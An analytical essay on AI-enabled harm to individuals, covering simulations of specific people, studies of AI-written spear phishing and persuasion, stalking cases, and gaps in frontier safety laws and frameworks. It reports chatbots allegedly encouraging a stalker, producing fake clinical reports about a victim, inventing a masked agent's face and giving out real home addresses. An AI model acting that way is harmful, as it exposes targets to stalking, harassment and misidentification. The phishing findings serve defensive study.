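By the 2024 measure, the best of these simulations would score 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% without using any information about the individual, so a high relative accuracy can overstate how well a simulation captures a specific person. The personal data still closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency.

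Few attackers have a two-hour interview with their target, but they might not need one. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking. A good profile might therefore be enough for a fair simulation, although the interviews covered people's whole lives, which most people's public traces do not.

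The interviews did not help predict what people did with money. In five economic games with real payments, the simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. An attacker usually wants to predict an action, such as a click or a payment, so this result is more relevant to attacks than the survey answers.

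### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins", language models each prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, and compared the answers of 1,784 of these people with those of their twins.

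On an accuracy scale where 1 means identical answers, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, one given nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Most of the 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped more with telling people apart, though the correlation across people between predicted and real answers was still low, averaging 0.20 for the twins and 0.15 with demographics alone.

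The two projects' results may differ because Park and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes close to those in the surveys and interviews, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions were of a new kind. The models also differed. Most of the digital-twin results come from GPT-4.1, and those twins' answers were closer to a generic model's than to those of the people they imitated. Park and colleagues' best simulations, on Opus 5.5, agreed with the person more often than with a generic simulation (73% against 64%). Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without getting better results overall, which suggests that the choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference.

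### Right on average, wrong about Petra

A simulation can predict a population well and still be wrong about the people in it. Suppose Petra and a colleague rate how much they lack control at work on a scale from 1 to 7. Petra answers 2 and her colleague answers 4, so the average is 3. Three imaginary models predict their answers:

| Model | Petra (true answer 2) | Colleague (true answer 4) | Average (true average 3) | Error per person |
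|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Models A and C both get the average exactly right because their errors cancel out. But A's predictions don't distinguish the two people, and C's put them in the wrong order. Only B ranks them correctly, although its average is the furthest off and its individual predictions are no closer than A's. Peng and colleagues use a similar pair of people to explain how extra data can improve correlation while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

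*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that reproduces the distribution of answers to European surveys without interviews or individual training records. On opinion surveys, changing about 6% of the simulated answers would make their distribution match the real one. This is useful to a pollster, but the system has no information about Petra, and the result doesn't show that anyone can predict her.

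Even correlations can mislead. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for personality, far above Zhu and colleagues' 0.27. But predictions from demographics alone reached 0.73, even though their errors were as large as those from predicting the average for everyone. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' paper calculated correlations across the questions each person answered, not across people. A model can do well on that measure just because most people rate themselves as more agreeable than anxious.

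The accuracy an attacker needs depends on how many targets he has. A fraudster with 5,000 names could profit from a model like B, even one with a correlation of 0.2, because it would help him choose whom to contact. Petra's former partner has only one target, so he needs the prediction about her to be right.

### Personal details in phishing emails

A phishing email poses as a trustworthy message to make someone click a link or reveal a password. Spear phishing tailors the email to one recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues) tested spear phishing on about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. The system started from email addresses, collected public information, and had language models write a profile of each target and then an email, for about $0.03 per message.

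Emails personalized by models got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, and generic ones from 3.9%. Generic emails did about equally well whether a human or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details, not fluent writing. Emails personalized by humans did much better, at 24.2%. An attacker could run the tested models on their own machines, and stronger models might narrow the gap with humans.

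People with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often, so more information does not necessarily make an attack more effective, and Petra's single staff page and few race results would not protect her.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect, but from a smaller study. It divided 101 participants into four groups. Among those who received fully automated spear-phishing emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% in the control group. Each percentage is based on only about 25 people. The control group received arbitrary phishing emails, which differed from the others in more than personal detail, so the gap overstates the effect of personalization alone.

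Neither experiment shows which details matter. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested emails that GPT-4o wrote for 180 American workers using four levels of detail about them, and collected 1,436 ratings. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing and only stated what they would do. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9%, when the model had only the name of the workplace, to 43.0%, when it also had the worker's name, job, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. The results for the two levels in between were not clearly different from those for the lowest.

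Details helped when they fitted the person's work but raised suspicion when they didn't. One participant distrusted a message because it mentioned lesson plans, which they don't write. In a third of the 329 comments about personal relevance, participants described it as a reason for doubt. The model wrote messages that didn't fit even though participants had supplied accurate facts about themselves. An attacker who worked from an agent's profile would also introduce the profile's mistakes.

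The emails in all three studies included facts about the target, so the studies measure profiling and writing more than modelling. They don't show whether an attacker who first tested messages on a simulation of Petra would do better than one who just mentioned her running club.

### Persuasion with and without personal data

Persuasion experiments come closer to testing whether it helps to model what someone thinks, and their results conflict. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tests personalization in political conversations. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others, the researchers also used demographic and political details, either to fine-tune the model or to train a second model that chose the most persuasive reply. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that personalization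 had a small effect compared with changes to the model's training or rhetorical strategy.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that the main factor in those experiments was how much factual information the replies contained. But it also cites 2024 work by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

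Personal context had a larger effect on a practical decision in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), raising the share of participants who reconsidered after an AI's advice from 35.0% to 59.2%. They reported feeling more influenced but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, likeable or competent. A person's trust in an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to how much its knowledge of them is affecting them.

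However, 35.0% reconsidered without any personal context. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people in a fictional scenario, likewise found that people deferred more readily to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant did not tailor its message. Some cues changed how persuasive the assistant was, but they had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it.

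Personal data may work mainly by making a message relevant, which would fit most of these results. A colleague's name gives Petra a reason to think an email is genuine, and a fact about her situation can bear on a choice she has to make. Knowing her age and party may do little to improve an argument about taxes. If so, an attacker would gain more from a few correct facts than from a theory of her personality. The experiments differ too much in their tasks and measures to settle the question.

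### Whose simulation is it?

Park and colleagues' participants consented to the study and received $60 for the interview and first round of surveys. A simulation of one of them is still person-targeted, but consent makes it acceptable for the research they joined. It is less clear what other uses their consent covers, since anyone with the transcript can ask the simulation questions that the interviewer never asked. The data behind Peng and colleagues' twins is public, without names, and has been downloaded about 15,000 times. Nissenbaum holds that an inferred fact falls under the norms for that kind of fact. On that view, someone who agreed to answer 500 questions has not necessarily agreed to a guess about their health.

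Public figures have published far more for a model to imitate. A journalist might rehearse an interview with a simulated senator, and a voter might ask how she would vote on a farm bill. These uses seem as unobjectionable as collecting her speeches, provided nobody presents the output as her words. The simulations may also be less accurate than they sound. The digital twins did worse on political questions than on others, and worse where one answer was more socially acceptable, though they simulated ordinary people, not politicians. If the voter asks the simulation whether the senator is ill, the voter is seeking a different type of information, as when the voter asked for her home address.

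Petra's former partner has years of private messages that she sent him under quite different norms. He could use them to simulate her and test different approaches on the simulation until one got a reply. As with the employer and Petra's work emails, the use is what changes. It is unknown how much he would gain, because he already knows her well and none of the studies above compares a simulation with the guesses of someone close to the person. Petra could also simulate him, perhaps to prepare for a difficult conversation about their shared flat, and most people would judge that differently even though the operation would be identical.

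A model can also present a wrong profile confidently. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model labelled 165 of 360 women as men and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it used technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American, so it could profile a 50-year-old woman who writes software in Lagos as a young man in the United States.

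An inaccurate profile still counts as person-targeted, because it makes a claim about one individual. It reveals less about the person than an accurate one, but it can do as much damage. If an employer's system wrongly infers that Petra is pregnant, she may lose a promotion over it and never learn why. The same mistake in a phishing email might protect her, because she would immediately be suspicious of a message congratulating her on the baby.

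## Harm to the target: violence, fear and mistaken identity

A wrong answer can harm the target or protect her, as with the false guess that Petra was pregnant. The AI system's role varied across documented cases, but most of the offenders already knew their victims and used AI for something other than finding them.

### Which harms need a correct answer

Stalking is repeated unwanted attention, such as following, watching or messaging someone, that causes fear or serious distress. Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, threats and isolation that someone, typically a partner or former partner, uses to dominate another person's daily life. Harassment is broader and includes campaigns by strangers who never go near the target. Loss of legal safety means exposure to arrest, deportation or punishment, for example when a government identifies a critic who has fled abroad.

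| Harm | Does the AI's answer have to be correct? |
|---|---|
| Physical attack | Yes, at least about the place. A wrong address moves the danger to whoever lives there |
| Stalking and coercive control | Yes for following someone. No for frightening her, since a bluff can work |
| Harassment | The contact details must work, but the content can be false |
| Loss of a job or legal safety | No. An employer or official only has to believe the answer |
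| Self-censorship | No. The target only has to think that someone could identify her |
| Injury to someone wrongly identified | No. The answer has to be wrong |

Self-censorship is the hardest of these to document, because it consists of things people don't write. If Petra hears that AI systems can identify who wrote anonymous posts, she may stop describing her seizures on the forum. She then loses the advice she went there for, and other members lose hers, even if nobody ever looks for her. An agent would probably fail to identify someone with so few public pages, but that makes little difference to her decision.

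### How common stalking is

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people aged 16 or over, 1.3% of that population, were stalked in 2019. The rate was 1.8% for women and 0.8% for men. 29% of victims reported the stalking to the police, so court cases cover a small and probably unrepresentative share of all stalking.

These figures predate consumer chatbots, so they are a useful baseline. Millions of people a year were already being stalked without the use of AI. Some of those stalkers used people-search sites, which copy public records, link them to named people and sell the result for as little as a few cents. Sherman (2026) writes in *Dear Chatbots* that abusers have used such sites for decades, and that the harm falls mostly on women, as well as on LGBTQ+ people and children.

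Even if AI helped stalkers in only a small share of cases, many people would be affected. At a hypothetical rate of one case in a hundred, there would be 34,000 victims a year in the United States alone. No official figure exists for the actual rate.

### What a home address can lead to

In June 2025 a gunman killed a Minnesota state representative and her husband at their home, and shot and wounded a state senator and his wife. He also targeted the homes of two other lawmakers, who were not harmed, according to Fortune (2025). One senator said officials told her the suspect had parked near her home that morning.

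Investigators found notebooks in the suspect's car. The Record, citing an FBI affidavit, reports that they contained the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, with the murdered representative's address next to her name. They also contained a note that most American property records are public, and two pages listing people-search sites.

It is less certain that those sites supplied the addresses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, writes in a fact sheet that the accused man used them to find the lawmakers' homes (EPIC (2025)). But The Minnesota Star Tribune, which examined the same notebook, reported that it was unclear whether he had used the sites or public records. He would not have needed AI to search either the sites or public records.

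The attacks show how much harm someone can do with a correct address and how little technology he needs to get one. A man who plans carefully and fills notebooks by hand can look up 45 addresses in a few evenings, and an AI agent would save him only that time. An agent could make more difference to someone acting in sudden anger, who would otherwise give up or calm down before he found the right website.

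Such a person can now get the same data by asking an AI system. When the technology site Futurism asked xAI's chatbot Grok about 33 private individuals, it returned correct current home addresses for at least ten, according to Sherman, and some of those answers cited a data broker. Removing Petra's address from people-search sites would therefore protect her from some chatbot users as well as people who visit the sites.

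### The prosecution of Brett Dadig

The best-known stalking case involving a chatbot is that of Brett Dadig, a Pittsburgh podcaster. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to 11 federal counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats against 11 women in five states. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) describes how he went to the women's homes and workplaces, followed them, and posted their pictures, names and locations online. He talked about breaking their jaws and fingers, and he violated court orders that two of the women had against him.

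In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

The indictment describes in detail how Dadig used ChatGPT, which he called his "therapist" and "best friend". Court Watch, an outlet that reports on court records, quotes much of this account. According to prosecutors, the chatbot encouraged him to continue the podcast because his "haters" meant money. When he asked about his future wife, it suggested that he might meet her at a gym and should keep messaging women and go to places where the "wife type" gathers.

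On this account, ChatGPT encouraged Dadig and suggested a kind of place, but it did not find anyone for him. Dadig himself met several of the women at fitness centres and published the women's details. Gyms in Pittsburgh had banned him for harassing women in the summer of 2024, months before the alleged crimes began. None of the four person-targeted operations appears in the published accounts of the indictment, so the case is weak evidence about locating or profiling, although people often cite it as an example of AI-assisted stalking.

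It is also hard to tell how much the encouragement mattered. Some of the chatbot's statements come from Dadig's retelling, and he may have picked out the flattering parts. According to TribLive's report of the plea hearing, the indictment alleges only that he "viewed" the replies as encouragement to continue harassing people. His lawyer told the court that Dadig had bipolar disorder and was severely mentally ill at the time, and that doctors had admitted him to hospital three times that autumn. Mania could explain much of the travelling and grandiosity without a chatbot. But someone in that state may also be more easily persuaded by a system that agrees with him at any hour, so the illness doesn't rule out a contribution from ChatGPT.

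The effects on the women are clearer. According to the indictment, one of them moved house, lost sleep and worked fewer hours because she was afraid he would come to her workplace. She lost income and a home, although nobody had dismissed or evicted her.

### A false psychological report

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously in San Francisco, accusing the company of enabling her former boyfriend to stalk her. The following details are allegations, not findings, from her lawyers' filing, Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026). He had GPT-4o analyse their break-up, and it produced dozens of psychological reports about her, styled as clinical assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Others accused her of "covert psychological abuse" or listed a citation style that does not exist.

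The woman told OpenAI that he had sent one of these analyses to her family, friends, business associates and managers. She suffered panic attacks, changed her daily routine and twice considered suicide. He also left her threatening voicemails. In January 2026 police arrested him on charges including assault with a deadly weapon, and a court found him unfit to stand trial.

If the allegations are true, this is modelling, and the reports could do harm even if they were inaccurate, as long as they looked professional to a manager who had never met the man.

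He already knew where she lived and knew or could reach her relatives and colleagues, so the AI did not give him access to her. He could also have written abusive letters without help, but the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), argues that the volume and speed of the documents made the harassment "qualitatively different". That is plausible, since few people could write dozens of long reports with scoring tables while also harassing someone. The reports' clinical tone may matter more than their number, but nobody has tested whether recipients believed them more than they would have believed an angry email.

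AI clearly added little in one part of the campaign. The man allegedly had ChatGPT convert a threatening message into Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters, before he sent it to her and her family. Free tools have done this conversion for decades.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also missed warnings about the man. Its automated system flagged his account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. The company closed the account but restored it the next day. When the woman reported him in November, a support agent called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. After she sued, OpenAI told reporters that it had suspended the relevant accounts and was reviewing her filing.

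### A plan that OpenAI reported

A chatbot conversation can also expose an offender. A Florida man described to ChatGPT a detailed plan to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's automated system detected the plan, and the company told the FBI, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). He wrote that he would wait in the car park of her gym with flowers and shoot her if she rejected him, as The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports. He told the chatbot that he had bought three guns, and he sent her photos of them.

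He later pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and avoided prison under a plea deal. He already knew which gym she used, so he did not need AI to locate her. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but without the chat logs the police would have had only her account of his calls, messages and photos. If he had planned the attack in a notebook, as the Minnesota suspect apparently did, no company would have had anything to report.

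### Fake images and a chatbot with a real address

Most of the other recent prosecutions involve fabrication. In September 2026, a man received 15 years in prison for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. It was the first sentence under a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). In June 2026, federal prosecutors charged a New York man with cyberstalking a college student in Georgia over several months, partly with AI-generated nudes, according to WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026).

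These offenders needed to know whom to depict and where to send the images, but the images were fake. People could make fake nudes with photo editing long before generative AI, but AI systems removed the need for skill and most of the work. In another case, which Court Watch describes from an FBI affidavit, a man allegedly used Grok to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew from working out together. He is also accused of swatting her home (making a false emergency call so that armed police rush there) and of sending anonymous accusations to her husband's employer. These acts required knowing the couple's address and the husband's workplace.

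In an older case, a Massachusetts man stalked more than a dozen women from 2008 to 2024, using over 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, and received nine years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Near the end of the stalking, he created chatbots that posed as his victims. If a user asked where the victim lived, the chatbot could give her real home address and invite the user over, according to 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*.

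The offender knew his victims personally, and the chatbot could reveal the woman's address only because someone had given it that information. The AI system therefore passed her address on to strangers but did not find her. Anyone who asks only whether AI located the victim could easily overlook this kind of help. The offender had impersonated women online by hand for years. A chatbot could do it while he slept and in many conversations at once, so more strangers might believe it and come to her door.

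### A face that Grok invented

On January 7, 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that within hours, users on X asked Grok to "unmask" him, and the chatbot turned stills from a witness's video into pictures of a man without a mask. Lead Stories (2026) found that the agent never appeared without his mask in the footage, before or after the shooting. Grok had no information about the covered part of his face and had to invent it. Hany Farid, a specialist in image analysis, told NPR that such enhancement can produce a clear picture that is useless for identifying anyone.

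A wrong name for the agent soon spread along with the pictures. At least two men with no connection to the shooting had that name. One owned a gun shop in Missouri, and woke to find people attacking his business's Facebook page or his own. He pointed out that he did not live in Minnesota or work for the immigration service. Another was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said it believed the campaign against him was coordinated. News organizations published the agent's real name soon afterwards.

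Grok fabricated the face, but nobody has shown that it supplied the name. NPR could not establish where the name came from, and *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) treats the altered pictures and the false name as separate errors. A person may have guessed the name or made it up. The picture probably still made the rumour more believable, because a name looks less like a guess and more like an identification when it is attached to a visible face instead of a mask.

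Social media users also made mistakes that day without AI. Briceño (2026) explains that they shared a real photo of another woman, taken from a university's Facebook page, as a picture of the woman who had died. Crowds have long used photos to misidentify people after violent events, but with AI they can now do it when no photo of the face exists. Someone could also submit an invented face to a face-search service, which might return a real person who resembles it.

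Wrong identifications could become more common as people use agents to put names to anonymous accounts, because an agent can return more wrong names than right ones when few of its targets can be found. Petra can protect herself from a correct identification by posting less, but that would not protect her from a false one. The Missouri shop owner was wrongly identified even though he had posted nothing that linked him to the shooting. He could easily prove he was somewhere else, but it is much harder to disprove an accusation of having written an anonymous post.

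### Why nobody knows how often it happens

None of the published accounts of these cases describes an AI system finding a victim or confirming where she was. This is weak evidence that it rarely happens, because of how the cases became known. Dadig talked about ChatGPT on his podcast, the man in San Francisco sent his victim the reports, and OpenAI alerted the FBI to the man in Florida. The fabricated pictures were made to be seen. A search for an address produces nothing that the victim or the public would see. If Petra's former partner asks a chatbot for her new street and then appears outside, she learns that he found her but not how.

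Even a victim who suspects AI was involved can rarely check. The woman in San Francisco does not have her stalker's chat logs, so her complaint relies on what he sent her and emails he copied her into. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and to provide copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The FBI needed a search warrant to obtain the prompts for the Grok videos. Police who can already prove stalking from messages and witnesses may have little reason to seek chat logs just to learn how the offender got an address.

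Incident trackers can't fill the gap, because they depend on the same court cases and news reports. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database's *Stalking victims* page listed one incident, the Dadig case, though other stalking cases may appear under different labels. A single entry can't measure a crime with millions of victims. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor whose summaries are AI-generated, so researchers have to check each one against the court record before counting it.

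News coverage can also overstate what happened. The IBTimes UK headline *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* does not match the account of the harassment in the San Francisco complaint, which describes false reports, encouragement and threats but no search for her whereabouts. A researcher relying on headlines would count this as a case of ChatGPT helping to locate a victim, which she had not alleged.

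AI companies are in the best position to produce a count because their systems receive the requests. But a company can see in its logs that a user asked for a woman's address without knowing whether he was her stalker, her cousin or a delivery driver, or whether he went there. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the model's developer would have no log of the request.

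## Is this a distinct class of risk? The argument and its objections

AI companies and lawmakers single out a few dangers from AI for special rules, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI itself. The case for treating person-targeted capabilities as another such class rests on four premises:

1. Grave harm to one person can be as serious, for that person, as harm in a disaster.
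2. Safety rules for the most advanced ("frontier") models set their thresholds by the size of a single event, so they miss harm that comes one victim at a time.
3. AI gives attackers real uplift, mainly by cutting the cost of each target.
4. Locating, identifying, profiling and modelling share enough structure, and enough defences, for developers to handle them together.

No single author has made the argument in this form, which is a reconstruction. Lawyers, companies and campaigners have defended or attacked parts of it, and several of them would reject its conclusion.

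### One victim at a time

The first premise is only that a woman whose former partner tracks her down and kills her loses as much as someone who dies in a chemical attack. A disaster can still deserve more attention because it has more victims and may destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors depend on.

However, most person-targeted searches end in an unwelcome email, an embarrassing discovery or nothing at all, rather than in violence. A critic can call this ordinary privacy harm that existing law covers. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Texas Law, takes roughly that view in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He wants regulators to concentrate on abilities that let attackers do what was previously impossible or impractical, such as designing pathogens, and thinks existing privacy frameworks "can be modestly adapted".

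Yet the same article calls AI's effect on privacy "something qualitatively different". A system can infer a pregnancy or an illness that nobody disclosed, and people can't consent in advance to the collection of facts they don't yet know about themselves. Frazier accepts that reasonable people may disagree about whether this is a new threat or a worse version of an old one. The answer probably varies among person-targeted capabilities. AI makes it slightly easier to look up someone's address, which is an old problem, but inferring an unstated diagnosis from two years of forum posts is closer to a new one.

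Existing law covers the worst cases, in that stalking and assault are crimes whether or not a chatbot is involved. But releasing a nerve agent is also a crime, and legislators still want developers to check in advance whether a model would help someone do it. Prosecution usually comes after the harm. By the time a judge sentenced Brett Dadig, one of his victims had already moved house and lost income.

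The objection does narrow the premise. It applies to violence, stalking, coercive control and exposure to arrest, and not to every intrusive profile.

### What the thresholds count

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foreseeable risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to over $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident".

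The incident must also take one of three forms. In the first, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user.

A man who uses a chatbot to find and attack his former partner therefore falls outside the definition, both because he has only one victim and because he commits the assault himself. Even if he used a chatbot's list of addresses to attack 51 people in one evening, none of the three forms would clearly fit, so lowering the threshold from 50 to 1 would not bring this kind of misuse under the law.

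SB 53 does cover harm to a single person elsewhere. Developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes "death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. A developer would have to tell the state if an agent escaped its control and injured one person, but the reporting rule would not obviously apply if a user directed the agent to injure that person.

New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, first set its threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amending bill on the New York State Senate's website changed this to "more than fifty people", with California's single-incident condition and the same three forms. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the final law uses this definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The change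 suggests that legislators cared more about consistency with California than about any theory of how many victims make a catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act has no such number. Its definition of "systemic risk" covers foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. A large number of separate attacks or a widespread loss of anonymity could in principle qualify. But the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act names only four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

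OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy both California and the EU code. The framework addresses the same four risks, and its definition of severe harm includes "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It describes harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations, elections and public opinion, so a fraudulent email aimed at Petra alone would not obviously count.

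Companies also have voluntary frameworks, which set higher thresholds than the state laws. The table compares the state laws with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the summary of industry practice in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

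| Source of the threshold | Severity | Must one event cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems | Not stated |
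| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars | Not stated |

The second premise is therefore only partly right. The state laws and the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with them include the single-event condition explicitly. The voluntary frameworks leave out person-targeted harm mostly because the total harm they require is so high. Thousands of separate attacks could reach OpenAI's total, but OpenAI also asks whether the harm is felt immediately or is impossible to remedy. A company could probably step in partway through a slow series of assaults, but that would not help the people already injured.

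The Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for these frameworks: added risk beyond existing tools, severity and scale, a credible route to extreme harm, and effects that are sudden or irreversible. A stalker's use of AI to find someone could credibly lead to a killing, which is irreversible, but the harm lacks the scale the Forum describes. The third premise concerns whether AI adds risk beyond existing tools.

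METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, some of which have since revised them. None of the policies lists the targeting of an individual as a threat. But two go beyond mass-casualty events, which shows that such policies can cover harms that fall on one person at a time. Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's includes unlawful discrimination at scale.

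The laws and the company policies probably share this gap because the laws grew out of the policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The agreement between the laws and the policies is therefore weak evidence that several groups of experts each considered person-targeted harm and decided to leave it out.

### A total that never triggers the threshold

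In the earlier hypothetical, AI helps the stalker in one in a hundred of the 3.4 million American stalking cases a year, or 34,000 cases. If one in 250 of those ended in a death or serious injury that would not have happened without the AI, that would be 136 people a year. Both rates are invented.

SB 53's casualty test is whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In the example, 136 assaults each kill or seriously injure one person, so none meets the test. A thousand times as many assaults would kill or seriously injure 136,000 people and still not meet it, because each incident would involve only one casualty.

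Working the example backwards avoids having to guess the second rate. If AI helps in 34,000 cases, the total passes 50 once more than one case in 680 ends in a serious injury that the AI made possible. That is one in 68,000 of all 3.4 million victims. Nobody knows whether the true rate is above or below this. The casualties would also be spread over several companies' models, including open-weight ones, so perhaps no single developer would be responsible for 50.

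Other industries set safety limits as rates, which reflect how often harm occurs as well as how severe it is, and so would capture repeated small harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, and British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do and leave the likelihood of harm implicit.

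OpenAI's voluntary framework already treats a larger volume of existing kinds of attacks as a danger in cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" level there if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A similar threshold for person-targeted capabilities might apply to a model that removes the bottleneck of an investigator's time.

### Should catastrophe teams take this on?

OpenAI defends its narrow scope in the same document by arguing that a high bar gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. It leaves lesser harms to other parts of its safety work. Anthropic likewise limits its policy to catastrophic risks and handles other concerns through its usage policy and research on societal impacts.

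A rough calculation supports them. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is one in a thousand, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, about seven times the 136 casualties in the example above. That probability is invented too, and the real one is at least as hard to estimate as the rate of AI-assisted assaults. But people can want a few specialists to work only on pandemics without believing that a pandemic is likely. Those specialists would also have little to add to a test about stalking.

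OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the new framework's criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument for this change "entirely unpersuasive". Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI but denied that this excuses OpenAI. Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI's model o3 for an opinion, and its response recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category.

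Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, though only for harm "at severe scale" (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In April 2026 it also introduced a lower set of thresholds for "less extreme risks" in certain domains that the announcement does not name. A company can therefore add a tier for less extreme risks without lowering its threshold for severe ones.

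Some people in AI safety would keep privacy out of their field altogether. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, a forum post written when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was new, argues for including it, but for reasons other than the four premises. It warns that a future AI with detailed data on everyone could simulate people well enough to manipulate them, and that humanity might then lose control of its own direction. The post sets aside the problem of people looking each other up because that does not threaten humanity as a whole.

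One commenter on the post, who had worked on targeted advertising, doubted even the narrower claim. The commenter wrote that most people fall into groups, so a manipulator can choose a strategy for the group and needs little data about the individual. The digital-twin experiments also suggest this, since 500 personal answers made the twins barely more accurate than a few demographic facts did. Another commenter said that the AI safety community should not treat privacy as an existential risk, partly because doing so would antagonize intelligence agencies.

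The post and its critics mostly assume that AI safety should deal with threats to humanity. Anyone who accepts that has a good reason to leave Petra's stalker to somebody else. The four-premise argument is consistent with that assumption. Under it, the biosecurity team doesn't have to work on stalking, but someone at the company has to set a threshold, test a new model against it before release and publish the result. A usage policy isn't enough, because a company can forbid stalking without measuring how good the new model is at finding people.

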